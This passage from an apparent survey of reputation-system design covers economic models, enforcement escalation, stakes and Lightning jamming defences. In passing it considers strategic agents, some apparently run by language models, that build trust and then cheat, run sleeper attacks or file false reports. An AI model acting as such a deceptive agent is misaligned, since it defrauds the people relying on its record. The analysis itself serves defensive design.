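An exclusion of six periods requires a record that goes back at least that far. But the latest rating alone could be enough in the trading model described at the start, where buyers know the seller's costs and abilities but can't observe its effort. Dellarocas (2005) calls this setting "pure moral hazard" in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*.

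In the earlier example from Dellarocas, a negative rating had to cost the seller about $14 on the next sale, which has a present value of $12.50 at a discount factor of 0.9. Taking about $2.13 off each of the next ten sales would have the same present value. It would deter cheating equally well, and an honest seller would still lose an average of $1.25 per sale.

A longer record helps when the whole penalty is more than the seller can lose on the next sale. If the seller has only $5 to lose on each sale, buyers have to withhold that $5 for four sales in a row. Similarly, the exclusion in the previous example took six periods because the cheat could lose at most *v* in each.

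Most sites publish a seller's average rating rather than cutting the seller off after a bad one, and averaging over a longer window gives each rating less weight. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) looks for the window that makes honesty the seller's best policy under the widest range of conditions.

A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose buyers pay a premium of $100 multiplied by the fourth power of the seller's average rating. A perfect average earns the full $100, an average of 0.9 earns $66, and an average of 0.5 earns $6. A seller with a perfect record then gets a single bad rating. The table shows the total premium the seller loses, in today's money.

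| Sales in the window | Loss at a discount factor of 0.95 | Loss at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | $99 |
| 8 | $265 | $316 |
| 18 | $234 | $335 |
| 50 | $136 | $304 |

With a longer window, a bad rating affects more sales but lowers the average less. The penalty is largest with a window of 8 sales for the less patient seller and 18 for the more patient one. If the premium were proportional to the average, a window of one sale would be best for both. A designer therefore can't choose the window without knowing how buyers react to the displayed average.

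Aperjis and Johari found that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful, as in this example, but higher-quality sellers less truthful. No single window suits every seller in a market with both kinds.

### Why reputations wear off

In a pure moral hazard setting, buyers know what the seller is like, but in practice a good reputation is often valuable because buyers are unsure. They may think the seller is a commitment type, who behaves well whatever the temptation, and an opportunist can profit by imitating one.

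Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when outcomes reveal behaviour only imperfectly, a seller can't indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that wouldn't make sense if everyone knew the seller's true type.

When buyers are almost sure that a seller is committed to honesty, they blame a bad outcome on bad luck, so the seller can cheat occasionally with little damage to its reputation. But the cheating raises its rate of bad outcomes, and buyers gradually learn from this. Suppose that one sale in ten goes wrong for a committed seller, and that an opportunist skips the effort in one sale in ten, so that 18% of its sales go wrong. If buyers start out 99% sure that the opportunist is committed, they will be 99% sure that it isn't after roughly 310 sales. If it skips the effort only once in a hundred sales, they will take about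 26,000 sales to become that sure.

These estimates assume that buyers remember every sale and know how often an opportunist would cheat. Honest trade can still continue under these assumptions. The seller in Dellarocas's model makes an effort even though everyone knows it is an opportunist, because a bad rating would cost it more than the effort. Over time, a seller loses only the extra trust it had because buyers were uncertain about it.

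Forgetting can preserve that uncertainty. *Learning under Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2009) shows that, in one class of games, reputations fade only if memory is unlimited. If outcomes are noisy enough, a player with limited memory may never learn anything. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) summarizes a similar finding from a 2011 paper by Ekmekci, that reputations can persist indefinitely when memory is limited.

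However, keeping a reputation alive doesn't guarantee steady good conduct. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2009) study a seller who faces a new buyer in each period. Each buyer sees only the seller's last *K* actions, not how much earlier buyers bought. Buyers think there is a small chance that the seller is committed to high quality. An opportunistic seller gains more by cheating when orders are large.

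Suppose *K* is three. For three periods after a fraud, buyers can see that the seller is an opportunist. They still buy from it because they know it wants a clean record and will behave well to get one, as long as their orders are too small to tempt it. As the fraud gets closer to dropping out of view, the seller has more to gain from continuing to behave well, so buyers can safely order more. Once the record is clean, a new buyer can't distinguish the seller from a committed one and places a large order, which gives the seller its best opportunity to cheat.

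This is a build-and-cheat cycle, but it doesn't rely on a crude average or on careless buyers. The buyers who know the truth profit from the seller's temporary good behaviour at the expense of a later buyer who doesn't know it.

### Partners who end the punishment early

The deterrence condition assumed that everyone refuses to deal with a cheat until the exclusion ends. Bhaskar and Thomas ask why anyone would refuse. In their model, large numbers of borrowers and lenders meet at random, and no pair meets twice. A borrower may default on purpose or, occasionally, because it can't repay. Lenders see only what a borrower did in the last *K* periods. Each lender cares only about its own loan, so it will turn away a past defaulter only if it expects another default.

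Under these conditions, showing lenders the full recent record makes lending collapse. Suppose lenders have agreed to shut out defaulters for six periods, the minimum for a gain of 5*v*. A borrower in the last of those periods will have a clean record in the next one, just like a borrower who never defaulted. Both have the same amount to lose from a new default, so if one would repay, the other would too. A lender who can see the date of the old default therefore makes the loan.

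Exclusion then lasts only five periods. A borrower loses 4.30*v* from it, less than the 5*v* gained by defaulting, so even borrowers with clean records stop repaying. Adding a seventh period doesn't help, because lenders would waive it for the same reason and then waive the sixth. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that the same reasoning rules out punishments of any length if the arrangement must withstand small random changes in what people gain from a loan.

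The proposed solution is to give lenders less information. A lender learns only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last *K* periods. It can no longer pick out the borrowers whose exclusion is about to end, so it has to treat everyone with a bad record the same.

With the same numbers, most of that group would default again. A new default restarts the six periods of exclusion. A borrower in the last period would lose 5.03*v* by defaulting, and so would repay. Borrowers at earlier stages would lose less and would default. The loss is 4.08*v* for one with an extra period still to serve, and 0.74*v* for one at the very start, who would miss most of those periods anyway. If the group contains equal numbers at each stage, only one in six would repay, so a lender does better to refuse them all.

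Lengthening the exclusion can at first make this group more likely to repay. With 12 periods, a new default carries a heavier penalty, and about 42% of the group would repay. With 100 periods, the share falls to 26%, since most of the group are still far from readmission. A lender that needs 30% of its loans repaid to break even would therefore lend to the group at 12 periods, but not at six or 100. Bhaskar and Thomas find that a long enough exclusion always stops lenders from lending to excluded borrowers, but that it may have to be longer than the exclusion needed to deter borrowers from defaulting.

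Very profitable loans are a harder case, because lenders may accept a high risk of default. The market can then settle into a pattern in which lenders sometimes lend to borrowers with bad records. Some of these borrowers default again, which restarts their exclusion. Likely reoffenders then build up among borrowers with bad records until lending to that group is no longer attractive. Borrowers benefit from this pattern, but lenders may earn little overall.

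Bhaskar and Thomas describe a stranger remedy that works for both sides, at least on paper. The system gives borrowers with several defaults the same good rating as those with none. Anyone with a single default has a strong reason to default again, so no lender will take the risk, and the exclusion holds. They concede that such a rule might be unappealing. An agent that could find one careless lender could also exploit it. A small application cost is more practical. Borrowers who plan to keep the money gain more from a loan than those who plan to repay, so lenders have reason to be suspicious of anyone with a bad record who applies despite the cost.

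### Hiding the recovery date

A record without dates hides the recovery date from potential partners, which keeps the exclusion in force. Offenders can still work out the date because they know when they offended. This is harmless if an agent loses more from the exclusion than it gains from the fraud, because it still has no reason to cheat. If it loses less, it can profit by offending again after every readmission.

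A designer could hide the readmission date from offenders too by clearing each bad record at random, say with a one-in-seven chance at the end of every period of exclusion. Exclusion would then last seven periods on average, and the offender would lose 5.1*v*, enough to deter a gain of 5*v*. Partners would have no reason to make exceptions, even if they could see when each offence happened, because nobody would ever be close to readmission and a party that offended again while excluded would lose only about 0.7*v*.

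The uncertainty would leave honest parties shut out 6.5% of the time instead of 5.7%, and about one exclusion in 22 would last more than 20 periods. Honest parties also couldn't plan around the date their exclusion ends, as some Swedish borrowers did by waiting for a clean record before applying for loans. A legal limit on how long a record may last would prevent the longest exclusions, but it would again give partners who know the dates an end point to anticipate.

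A strategic agent can still watch its record and cheat once the record clears, so deterrence depends on how much the agent loses by being excluded, whether or not the clearing date is random.

### When deleting bad records improves a market

Bhaskar and Thomas report that Elul and Gottardi counted 113 countries with credit bureaus and found that 90% of them limit how long a default stays on file. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2007) examines when such a limit does more good than harm. In its model, entrepreneurs repeatedly borrow to finance risky projects. Lenders can't observe how hard an entrepreneur works or which entrepreneurs are naturally safer.

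Forgetting defaults weakens entrepreneurs' incentive to work hard before a default, because failure does them less harm, but it can restore that incentive afterwards. An entrepreneur known to be risky has little reputation left to protect. If lenders can't see the default, they treat the entrepreneur like safer ones, and working hard to keep that standing becomes worthwhile again.

In the deterrence condition, forgetting reduces the penalty for a first offence but increases *v*, the profit per period, for someone who has already offended. If a visible default halves an entrepreneur's *v*, deterring a fraud worth five times the original *v* takes an exclusion of 15 periods rather than six.

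Elul and Gottardi conclude that the best law requires some forgetting if entrepreneurs are patient enough and laziness doesn't waste too much. The government has to impose it, because no lender would willingly ignore a default it could see.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, find a benefit from forgiveness even when sellers can't choose how to behave. Each seller is either good or bad and switches between the two at random, for example when a firm changes managers. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth and always report truthfully. Trade depends on records when a product from a randomly chosen seller is worth less than it costs to make.

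Suppose a product costs $100 to make. It is worth $200 to the buyer if the seller is good and nothing if the seller is bad, and 40% of sellers are good at any time. An average product is then worth $80. Each seller has about one chance a month to sell, and about every ten months its quality is drawn afresh, with a 40% chance of being good. The chance that a seller is good *t* months after a bad record is

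$$0.4 \times \left(1 - e^{-0.1\,t}\right)$$

This rises towards 40% without reaching it, so a buyer who can see an old bad record will never offer as much as $80. A seller with one bad record therefore never sells again, even if it has become good. Since every seller eventually turns bad, permanent records end up excluding everyone and the market shuts down.

Deleting bad records after a while prevents this. Sellers whose records are deleted join newcomers and others without a visible record, and buyers judge the group by its average. By Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas, the best time to delete a bad record in this example is after about 6.9 months. At that point the seller has a 20% chance of being good, so its product is worth $40 on average, far below its cost. Letting the seller trade still benefits the market, because the sale reveals whether the seller has improved. A single buyer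 wouldn't pay for that information, since most of the benefit goes to later buyers.

Good records have to disappear much sooner, within about seven weeks in the example. While they remain visible, buyers can tell good sellers from those without a record, and the average quality of sellers without a record falls. If it falls too far, nobody buys from them, and sellers whose bad records have expired never get a chance to prove themselves. Deleting good records quickly would also make it harder for a sleeper to build up a record of years of good conduct.

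Elul and Gottardi recommend nearly the opposite, which is to forget defaults but remember repayments forever. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that in their own model this policy would shut down a market with low average quality. The recommendations differ because different things are random in each model. Elul and Gottardi's entrepreneurs need a reputation worth working for, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's sellers mainly need someone to try them again.

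Strategic sellers further narrow the choice of how long to keep bad records. In an extension with patient sellers who know their own quality, a good seller with a bad record may sell at a loss just to get a good review. In the example, the market would have to delete bad records within 2.9 months to remove that temptation. Borrowers can't do the same, because someone who needs a loan to start a project can't start it at a loss.

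Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also let sellers make an effort to improve their chances of being good, and deletion still works if the effort is cheap enough. But this effort affects a seller's quality only after its next random change, so the extension doesn't cover a capable seller who picks a moment to take the money and ship nothing. Against that seller, a record that disappears after 2.9 months deters only frauds worth less than about three months of honest profit.

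## Recovery that becomes slower after each offence

If every offence carries the same penalty, a cheat can repeat the build-and-cheat cycle indefinitely. A recovery rule can require more good conduct after each offence than after the last, much as courts often give repeat offenders longer sentences. This makes the cycle harder to repeat, but it also penalises honest parties who make more than one mistake.

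### How AER works

AER, Salehi-Abari and White's own model, builds on Yu and Singh's score, where each good act closes a fraction *a* of the gap to 1 and an offence divides that gap by 1 + *b*. In AER, every offence permanently changes both settings. At offence number *i*, they become

$$a_i = a_{i-1}\,(1 - |b_{i-1}|), \qquad b_i = b_{i-1} - \gamma\,(1 + b_{i-1})$$

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the rule gets stricter. Salehi-Abari and White call it the discounting factor, but it is unrelated to the value of future income. The new settings apply immediately, including to the offence that triggered them.

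Adding 1 to both sides of the second formula makes it simpler:

$$1 + b_i = (1-\gamma)(1 + b_{i-1})$$

If *γ* is 0.1, 1 + *b* shrinks by a tenth with each offence, so each offence widens the gap more than the last. Meanwhile *a* also shrinks, so each good act closes less of the gap. The number of good acts needed to get back to the score before the offence is

$$\theta_i = \frac{\ln(1+b_i)}{\ln(1-a_i)}$$

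Salehi-Abari and White prove that *θ* increases with every cycle, so no fixed number of good acts per offence can keep the cycle going forever. The table starts from *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.2 and *γ* = 0.1, one of the settings in their simulations.

| Offence | *a* | *b* | Good acts to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.080 | −0.28 | 4 |
| 2nd | 0.058 | −0.35 | 7 |
| 3rd | 0.037 | −0.42 | 14 |
| 4th | 0.022 | −0.48 | 29 |
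| 5th | 0.011 | −0.53 | 65 |
| 6th | 0.005 | −0.57 | 158 |

Recovering from the tenth offence takes about 13,600 good acts. Recovering from twelve offences takes about 300,000 in total, compared with about 25 under Yu and Singh's original rule, where the settings stay fixed.

The theorem assumes an agent that cheats whenever its score reaches the threshold. An agent needs far fewer good acts if it performs them all before its first offence, while each one still closes a tenth of the gap. After 99 good acts in a row, its score is 0.99997. It can then commit ten offences and still have a score of 0.91. The eleventh lowers it to 0.64. An agent that returned to the threshold after each offence would need about 19,400 good acts to commit the same eleven offences. AER therefore resists the build-and-cheat cycle far better than it resists a sleeper attack.

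### The honest agent's sixth mistake

An honest agent that makes one mistake in every hundred acts has 99 good acts between mistakes. That is enough to recover from the fifth mistake, which takes 65 good acts, but not from the sixth, which takes 158. From then on, each mistake lowers its score by more than the agent can regain before the next one.

The agent doesn't lose its customers immediately, because its early good acts have brought its score extremely close to 1. With a trust threshold of 0.8, it remains trusted until its 22nd mistake, when its score drops from 0.97 to 0.62. By then *a* is so small that the agent could not recover in any realistic time. A seller with 100 sales a day would reach this point in about three weeks, while a seller with one sale a month would take 50 years to make its sixth mistake.

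A designer could limit sleeper attacks by capping the score at 0.99. The sleeper could then commit only six offences in a row before falling below 0.8. But the honest agent would fall below 0.8 at its ninth mistake instead of its 22nd, because the cap also removes the reserve that protected it.

Being more careful only delays the problem. An agent that makes one mistake in a thousand acts can no longer recover fully after its eighth mistake, because the formulas make both settings stricter after every offence and never relax them. Salehi-Abari and White don't discuss accidental offences in their AAAI paper. They prove that AER is forgiving, meaning that a finite number of good acts always restores the score, but an agent may never get the chance to perform that many.

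Nobody seems to have tested AER on agents run by language models. Recent designs for AI agents more often use a fixed penalty, as in Ye and Steinhardt's test where each false report counted three times.

### Remembering bad conduct longer than good

A milder way to slow recovery is to let bad records fade more slowly than good ones. Sun, Han and Liu proposed this idea, called adaptive forgetting, as a defence against on-off attacks. The effect is easiest to see in a simple version that keeps separate totals of good and bad records, *G* and *B*, and multiplies each by its own factor whenever a new record arrives:

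$$G \to r_G\,G, \qquad B \to r_B\,B, \qquad \text{with } r_B > r_G$$

The new record then adds 1 to one of the totals, and the two totals give the usual Beta score.

With a threshold of 0.9 and both factors at 0.9, an agent that cheats whenever it reaches the threshold needs about 17 good acts per offence. Raising the factor for bad records to 0.98 increases this to about 84. Unlike AER, this rule limits how slow recovery can become, because old offences eventually fade. The agent can repeat the cycle forever, but it cheats about a fifth as often as it does when both factors are 0.9.

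The unequal factors also make the score misleading. Over its lifetime, a bad record influences the score five times as much as a good one, so an honest agent that fails once every fifty acts never scores above about 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 therefore permanently excludes an agent that succeeds 98% of the time. TrustGuard's unequal weights for rising and falling scores involve a similar trade-off.

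Some designs for wireless sensor networks try to separate accidents from attacks instead. In these networks, a weak radio link can make a working sensor appear to misbehave. Chae, Dipippo and Sun (2012), in *Predictability trust for Wireless Sensor Networks*, warn that such faults cause false alarms if sensors have no way to regain trust. They propose a recovery scheme meant to distinguish temporary errors from deliberate alternation between good and bad behaviour, and Chae and colleagues later tested a scheme with the same aim in simulations. O2Trust, the design in *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks*, includes each sensor's past misbehaviour in its trust value.

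A cheat can respond by making its offences look like accidents, for example by spacing them irregularly. This puts it at a disadvantage, as it did the randomly timed nodes in the TrustGuard simulations. But a cheat needs only a few well-chosen frauds to make a profit, and so few are hard to distinguish from accidental faults.

### Harrington's two groups

Escalation can also change how closely someone watches an offender. Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules that regulators rarely enforced with fines. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites figures from Connecticut, where regulators issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221. Firms may have complied less than the records suggested. A 1979 government report, also cited by Heyes,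 estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. Firms in the lax group face few inspections and small fines, while those in the strict group face more inspections and larger fines. If an inspector catches a firm in the lax group breaking the rules, the firm moves to the strict group. If an inspector finds a firm in the strict group obeying the rules, the firm has some chance of moving back.

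Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give an example in which firms in the lax group face a 20% chance of inspection and a $50 fine, while those in the strict group face a 50% chance and a $300 fine. A firm in the strict group that breaks the rules can therefore expect to pay $150 per period. If obeying costs $200, the fine alone wouldn't make it obey.

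The chance to leave the strict group provides an additional reason. Let *p* be the chance of inspection and *F* the fine, with 1 for the lax group and 2 for the strict one. Let *u* be the chance that a firm moves back after passing an inspection, and *d* the discount factor. A formula that Friesen (2001) derives in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* gives the highest cost at which a firm in the strict group will still obey:

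$$p_2F_2 + \frac{d\,p_2\,u\,(p_2F_2 - p_1F_1)}{1 - d\,(1-p_1)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to $150 + $225 × *u*. If a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of moving back, it will obey at any cost up to $352.50. At 10%, the limit falls to $172.50. Making it harder to leave the strict group therefore weakens the incentive to obey there, because passing an inspection is less likely to get the firm out.

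Easy exit has a drawback, however. A firm with moderate costs obeys in the strict group and breaks the rules as soon as it returns to the lax one. The share of periods in which it breaks the rules is

$$\frac{p_2\,u}{p_1 + p_2\,u}$$

At a 90% chance of return, this is 69%. For a firm with compliance costs of $200, the regulator does best to lower the chance to about 22%, the lowest level at which obeying is still worthwhile. The firm then breaks the rules 36% of the time. If the chance is any lower, the firm stops obeying altogether.

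Harrington's scheme thus allows a build-and-cheat cycle but is designed to make the period of good behaviour last as long as possible. That can be a sensible compromise when the law or a firm's lack of money limits the fine. But Friesen points out that dividing firms into groups offers no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. Full compliance requires the expected fine in the lax group to exceed the cost of obeying, so the strict group is never used.

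Friesen proposes moving firms into the strict group at random instead of inspecting the lax group for violations. Firms would still have to pass an inspection to leave it. This achieves the same rate of compliance with fewer inspections, but it isn't feasible when the regulator wants very high compliance or when complying costs too much.

#### A laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 university students, who earned money by choosing whether to comply or violate in each period. In the lax group, the students mostly violated, as predicted. In the strict group, with a compliance cost of 200 experimental dollars, they should have violated every time when the chance of return was 10% and never when it was 90%. They violated 49% of the time when the chance was 10% and 37% of the time when it was 90%.

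The students responded to the incentives, but much less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan found that the results fit people who choose the more profitable option more often than not. They found no sign that risk aversion explained the difference. An agent that calculated more accurately would presumably follow the model more closely, and so cheat more consistently in the lax group.

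#### A group with no way out

Greenberg had earlier proposed a third group for tax inspection. Offenders enter it if inspectors catch them again while they are in the strict group, and they never leave. According to Cason and Gangadharan, this can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

How soon an honest firm reaches the third group depends on how easily it can leave the strict group. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant firm in 1% of inspections, the other numbers stay as before, and a firm has a 90% chance of return after a clean inspection, an honest firm takes about 45,000 periods on average to reach the third group. With a 10% chance of return, it takes only about 5,700, because the firm spends longer in the strict group, where a second false accusation is final.

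With only two groups, the same honest firm suffers little. It pays a $50 fine after a false accusation in the lax group, then leaves the strict group after a little over two periods on average if the chance of return is 90%. The penalty for its later mistakes is no heavier than for its first. Both honest parties and cheats therefore do much better than under AER.

### Does escalation work on real polluters?

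Evidence from American air pollution rules suggests that escalation can be valuable. Plants that repeatedly break these rules face high fines and may become "high priority violators". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated that ending escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage constant would require raising fines by 519%. Because these figures predict what would happen under a different policy, they depend on the model being right about how plants plan.

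Shimshack and Ward (2018) found a reason not to concentrate every penalty on repeat offenders. Under the Clean Water Act, one additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. This was mainly because infrequent violators seldom broke the rules, so regulators could maintain the threat of a sanction while seldom having to carry it out. These firms weren't much more responsive to the threat than frequent violators.

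The two results are compatible because Blundell and colleagues compare escalation with no escalation, while Shimshack and Ward ask where one more sanction would do the most good. Shimshack and Ward's argument matters most where sanctions take up staff time, and less on a website that lowers scores automatically. Infrequent violators also probably include many honest parties that had an accident, so harsher first penalties would hurt them too.

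### Protecting honest parties from escalation

A designer can soften an escalating rule in several ways, but a strategic agent can use each of them too.

#### Penalties scaled to severity

AER counts a late parcel and a $1,000 theft equally. This harms a seller that makes many small mistakes and encourages a cheat to steal as much as possible each time. Heyes explains the general principle, known as marginal deterrence, that once a firm has decided to break a rule, the size of its violation depends on how much the penalty rises with that size.

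The rule could instead count offences in proportion to the loss, so that a $10 mishap counts as a hundredth of a $1,000 fraud. An honest seller whose mistakes are mostly small would then take far longer to reach the steep part of AER. A cheat would gain nothing by splitting a $1,000 fraud into a hundred $10 frauds if buyers reported every loss, but many might not bother to report $10. If the rule ignores losses below $20, the cheat can take $19 at a time without penalty.

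#### An allowance for expected errors

The designer could also count only offences that exceed a normal error rate. Suppose an honest agent fails at random in 1% of its acts, and the rule forgives up to three failures in each batch of 100. The agent exceeds the allowance in about one batch in 54. Under AER, it would reach its sixth counted offence after about 32,000 acts instead of 600.

A careful agent that never fails by accident can use the whole allowance for fraud. It can cheat on the three largest deals in every batch of a hundred acts without ever triggering the escalation. Reducing the allowance to two limits this agent to two frauds per batch, but the honest agent then exceeds the allowance in about one batch in 13.

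An agent with a normal error rate can wait until near the end of a batch and use whatever remains of its allowance. This strategy requires some skill, since the language models that acted as merchants in earlier experiments badly overshot such an allowance.

#### Fading of the offence count

For example, AER could reverse one escalation step after every 50 good acts. An honest agent that fails once in a hundred acts would then usually have at most one or two offences on its count, and would never stay in the steep part of the table for long.

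But AER's main theorem would no longer hold. A cheat could commit about one offence per 50 good acts indefinitely, because its count would fall as fast as it rose. That is still far less often than Yu and Singh's original rule allows.

The rate at which offences fade sets the long-run rate of cheating. This rate has to be higher than the honest error rate, or honest agents will gradually accumulate offences. A cheat that makes accidental errors at the honest rate can then commit fraud at a rate equal to the difference. If offences faded with time instead of with good acts, a cheat could also reduce its count by staying idle.

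#### Appeals

An appeal lets an honest party remove a mistaken record without weakening the rule for everyone else. It works well when there is clear evidence, such as a courier's receipt showing that a parcel arrived. It doesn't help a party that did fail, but by accident.

Escalation makes appeals most valuable to repeat offenders. Under AER, a successful appeal against a first offence saves four good acts. A successful appeal against a sixth saves 158, and also keeps the number required after the next offence from rising. An honest newcomer may decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble, while a cheat with five earlier offences has a strong reason to contest the sixth.

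Harsher penalties also make it more worthwhile to spend money fighting them. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which a firm can reduce what it pays by either polluting less or hiring better lawyers. In that model, a stricter standard leads firms that already break it to spend more on lawyers and less on cleaning up. Heyes also quotes a head of the US Environmental Protection Agency saying that four out of five of the agency's decisions were contested in court.

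A platform could charge a fee for each appeal and refund it if the appeal succeeds. If reviewers never made mistakes, this would discourage hopeless appeals at no cost to innocent parties. In practice, an honest seller with weak evidence could lose both the appeal and the fee, while a cheat who can forge a receipt would get the fee back.

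## Deposits, exposure limits and unannounced tests

A designer who can't stop a cheat from regaining trust can still limit what the cheat gains by abusing it. Losing a deposit costs the cheat money even if the cheat no longer cares about its score, and a limit on open deals caps what it can take in one betrayal.

### What a stake adds

A stake is a deposit that an agent loses, in whole or in part, if others find that it has misbehaved. The agent can't recover the money by taking a new name.

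*Tempting the Agent* adds a stake to the choice between stealing customers' money and continuing to earn fees on it. The agent must lock up an amount equal to a share *s* of the business it handles. Each unit of locked capital costs it *a* per period, because the agent could have earned a return on that money elsewhere. When reputation changes very slowly, the temptation to steal becomes

$$\left(\theta - s - \frac{f - a\,s}{1-\beta}\right)v \;-\; \kappa \;+\; K$$

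As before, *θ* is the share of the business *v* that a thief can take, *f* is the honest fee, *β* is the discount factor, *κ* is the cost of starting again and *K* is the value of a new start.

An agent who steals loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays *a* per unit of stake in every period, which has a present value of *a*/(1 − *β*). If *a* is below 1 − *β*, keeping the stake locked forever costs less than losing it, so a larger stake reduces the temptation to steal at every level of reputation.

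If *a* is above 1 − *β*, a larger stake can increase temptation for agents with a lot of business. With *a* at 0.03 and a discount factor *β* of 0.98, each extra dollar of stake costs an honest agent $1.50 over time but a thief only $1. But these agents are unlikely to steal anyway. With the fee of 0.06 used in the main example, raising the stake from nothing to 10% raises the busiest agent's temptation from −2.32 to −2.27, and theft is profitable only when temptation is above zero.

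Gatta and colleagues prove that, in this slow-moving case, raising the stake never enlarges the set of reputations at which theft pays. They assume that locked capital costs less than the fee (*a* < *f*). If *a* is above 1 − *β*, then *f* is too, and the future fees on a dollar of business are worth more than the dollar. Only agents with little business could still gain by stealing, and a larger stake reduces their number. The proof doesn't cover stakes so expensive that honest agents lose money on every job.

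In their full numerical solutions, too, a larger stake generally made theft profitable at fewer reputation levels. The next table uses their slow-change formula with *a* = 0.03, a discount factor of 0.9 and the other settings from the main example.

| Stake, as a share of business | Volume above which theft pays | Share of reputations at which theft pays | Cost to an honest agent, as a share of its fee |
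|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 48% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.69 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 10% | none | 0% | 5% |

The third column weights every combination of rating level and maturity equally. The 17% of combinations that remain at a 5% stake are the best reputations, so the agents with them may handle most of the market's money.

A 10% stake can deter the theft of 70% of an agent's business because the thief also loses future fees. An agent leaving for good has no future fees to lose and no restart to pay for, so deterring it takes a stake of about 66%. A stake that large would cost honest agents a third of their fee. If reviewers wrongly took an honest agent's stake in 1% of periods, the agent would lose another 11% of its fee on average.

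The market also has to hold the stake until buyers have had time to discover a fraud. If that takes 14 days, a seller that can withdraw its stake after 10 days can cheat without losing it.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, effort improves an agent's reputation and brings in more business. A stake makes that business less profitable, so honest agents put in the same effort or less. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying a return on the stake, or accepting assets that have few other uses.

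### Trust held against each sale

The units of trust in Kerr and Cohen's Basic Trunits work like a deposit. A seller needs enough units to cover each sale, with larger sales requiring more, and the market operator blocks any sale the seller can't cover. The operator holds the units required for a sale until the buyer reports back, so the seller can't use them for another sale in the meantime. An honest seller gets them back with a few extra, and a cheat loses them.

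Sellers who cheated at random earned nothing under this system because they soon ran out of units. Holding units should also stop a seller from cheating many buyers before the first complaint, but the reputation lag attack still earned as much as honest trade because each new account came with a starting balance. But without that balance, honest newcomers couldn't sell anything.

Kerr and Cohen call the system's other weakness surplus trust. Suppose each dollar of sales requires one unit, and an honest sale returns 10% more units than it used. A seller with $100 of sales a day and a 14-day wait for reports needs 1,400 units. Each confirmed $100 sale adds ten surplus units. After ten honest sales, the seller has 100 spare units, enough to cheat on the eleventh without losing any business, so surplus trust allows the build-and-cheat cycle again.

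A reward of 1% would reduce the cheating to one sale in 101. But honest sellers need spare units to grow. A seller that uses its whole balance can double its sales in about three and a half months with a 10% reward, but needs more than two and a half years with a 1% reward.

A sleeper can also save its spare units. After 1,000 honest days, the seller in this example would have 11,400 units and could take up to $11,400 at once if it found enough buyers. Trunits therefore limits the damage from a departing seller but does not prevent it.

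*AgentValve* limits the total a group of dishonest agents can take. Each link between agents carries a limited amount of trust, measured in dollars. A payment goes through only if the links from the payer to the payee have enough unused trust to cover it. The system reserves that trust until the payer reports on the job. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one uses it up.

If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a dishonest group, the group can put at most $20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any time. As under max-flow, opening more accounts doesn't raise this limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, losses stayed within the limit. A sleeper can still earn more trust by serving customers well before it cheats.

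Dishonest buyers can attack AgentValve by falsely reporting bad service, which uses up trust that honest buyers need. A buyer must first pay honest sellers and report good service to get access to that trust. AgentValve also limits the number of links a payment can cross. If the limit is four, each dollar the attacker has paid honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

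### Making reputation as expensive as the damage it allows

The Lightning Network carries Bitcoin payments along chains of computers, called nodes, that earn small fees for forwarding them. Two neighbouring nodes share a channel, which can hold only a limited number of unfinished payments. In a jamming attack, someone fills a channel with payments and leaves them unfinished for up to two weeks, so the channel can't carry honest payments that would earn fees.

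*Hybrid Jamming Mitigation*, a 2024 post by developers working on a defence, describes a reputation system meant to make trust cost about as much as the damage an attacker could do with it. Each node reserves part of a channel for payments from neighbours with a good reputation. A neighbour qualifies if

$$\text{fees it brought in over six months} - \text{risk of its open payments} \;\geq\; \text{channel's revenue over two weeks}$$

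The node calculates the risk as if the neighbour will hold every payment until it expires, and it counts one lost fee for every 90 seconds. A payment that can stay open for about 27 hours counts as 1,067 lost fees. If a channel earns $100 in two weeks and a neighbour has brought in $130 in six months, the neighbour has $30 to spare. That is enough for two such payments with one-cent fees, but not three.

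The developers tested the system on a network of 50 nodes and invited others to attack it. When attackers built up a reputation and used it to block a channel, they paid the target about 20% more than it would normally have earned in two weeks.

Another attack got around the system by making honest neighbours look bad. The attacker opened cheap channels that attracted honest payments, then held each payment for five hours. The target node attributed the delays to the neighbours that had sent the payments, so those neighbours lost their reputations. The target's revenue fell to 15% of normal, while the attacker paid only minor fees and the cost of opening 11 channels.

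The developers then changed the system to consider the reputation of the node that receives a forwarded payment. *Outgoing Reputation*, their October 2025 post, reports new simulations in which an attacker had to spend 296 times the target's normal revenue on reputation to block every payment slot in a channel. Tying up the channel's money cost about 3,900 times that revenue. In both cases, the target received roughly as much as the attacker spent.

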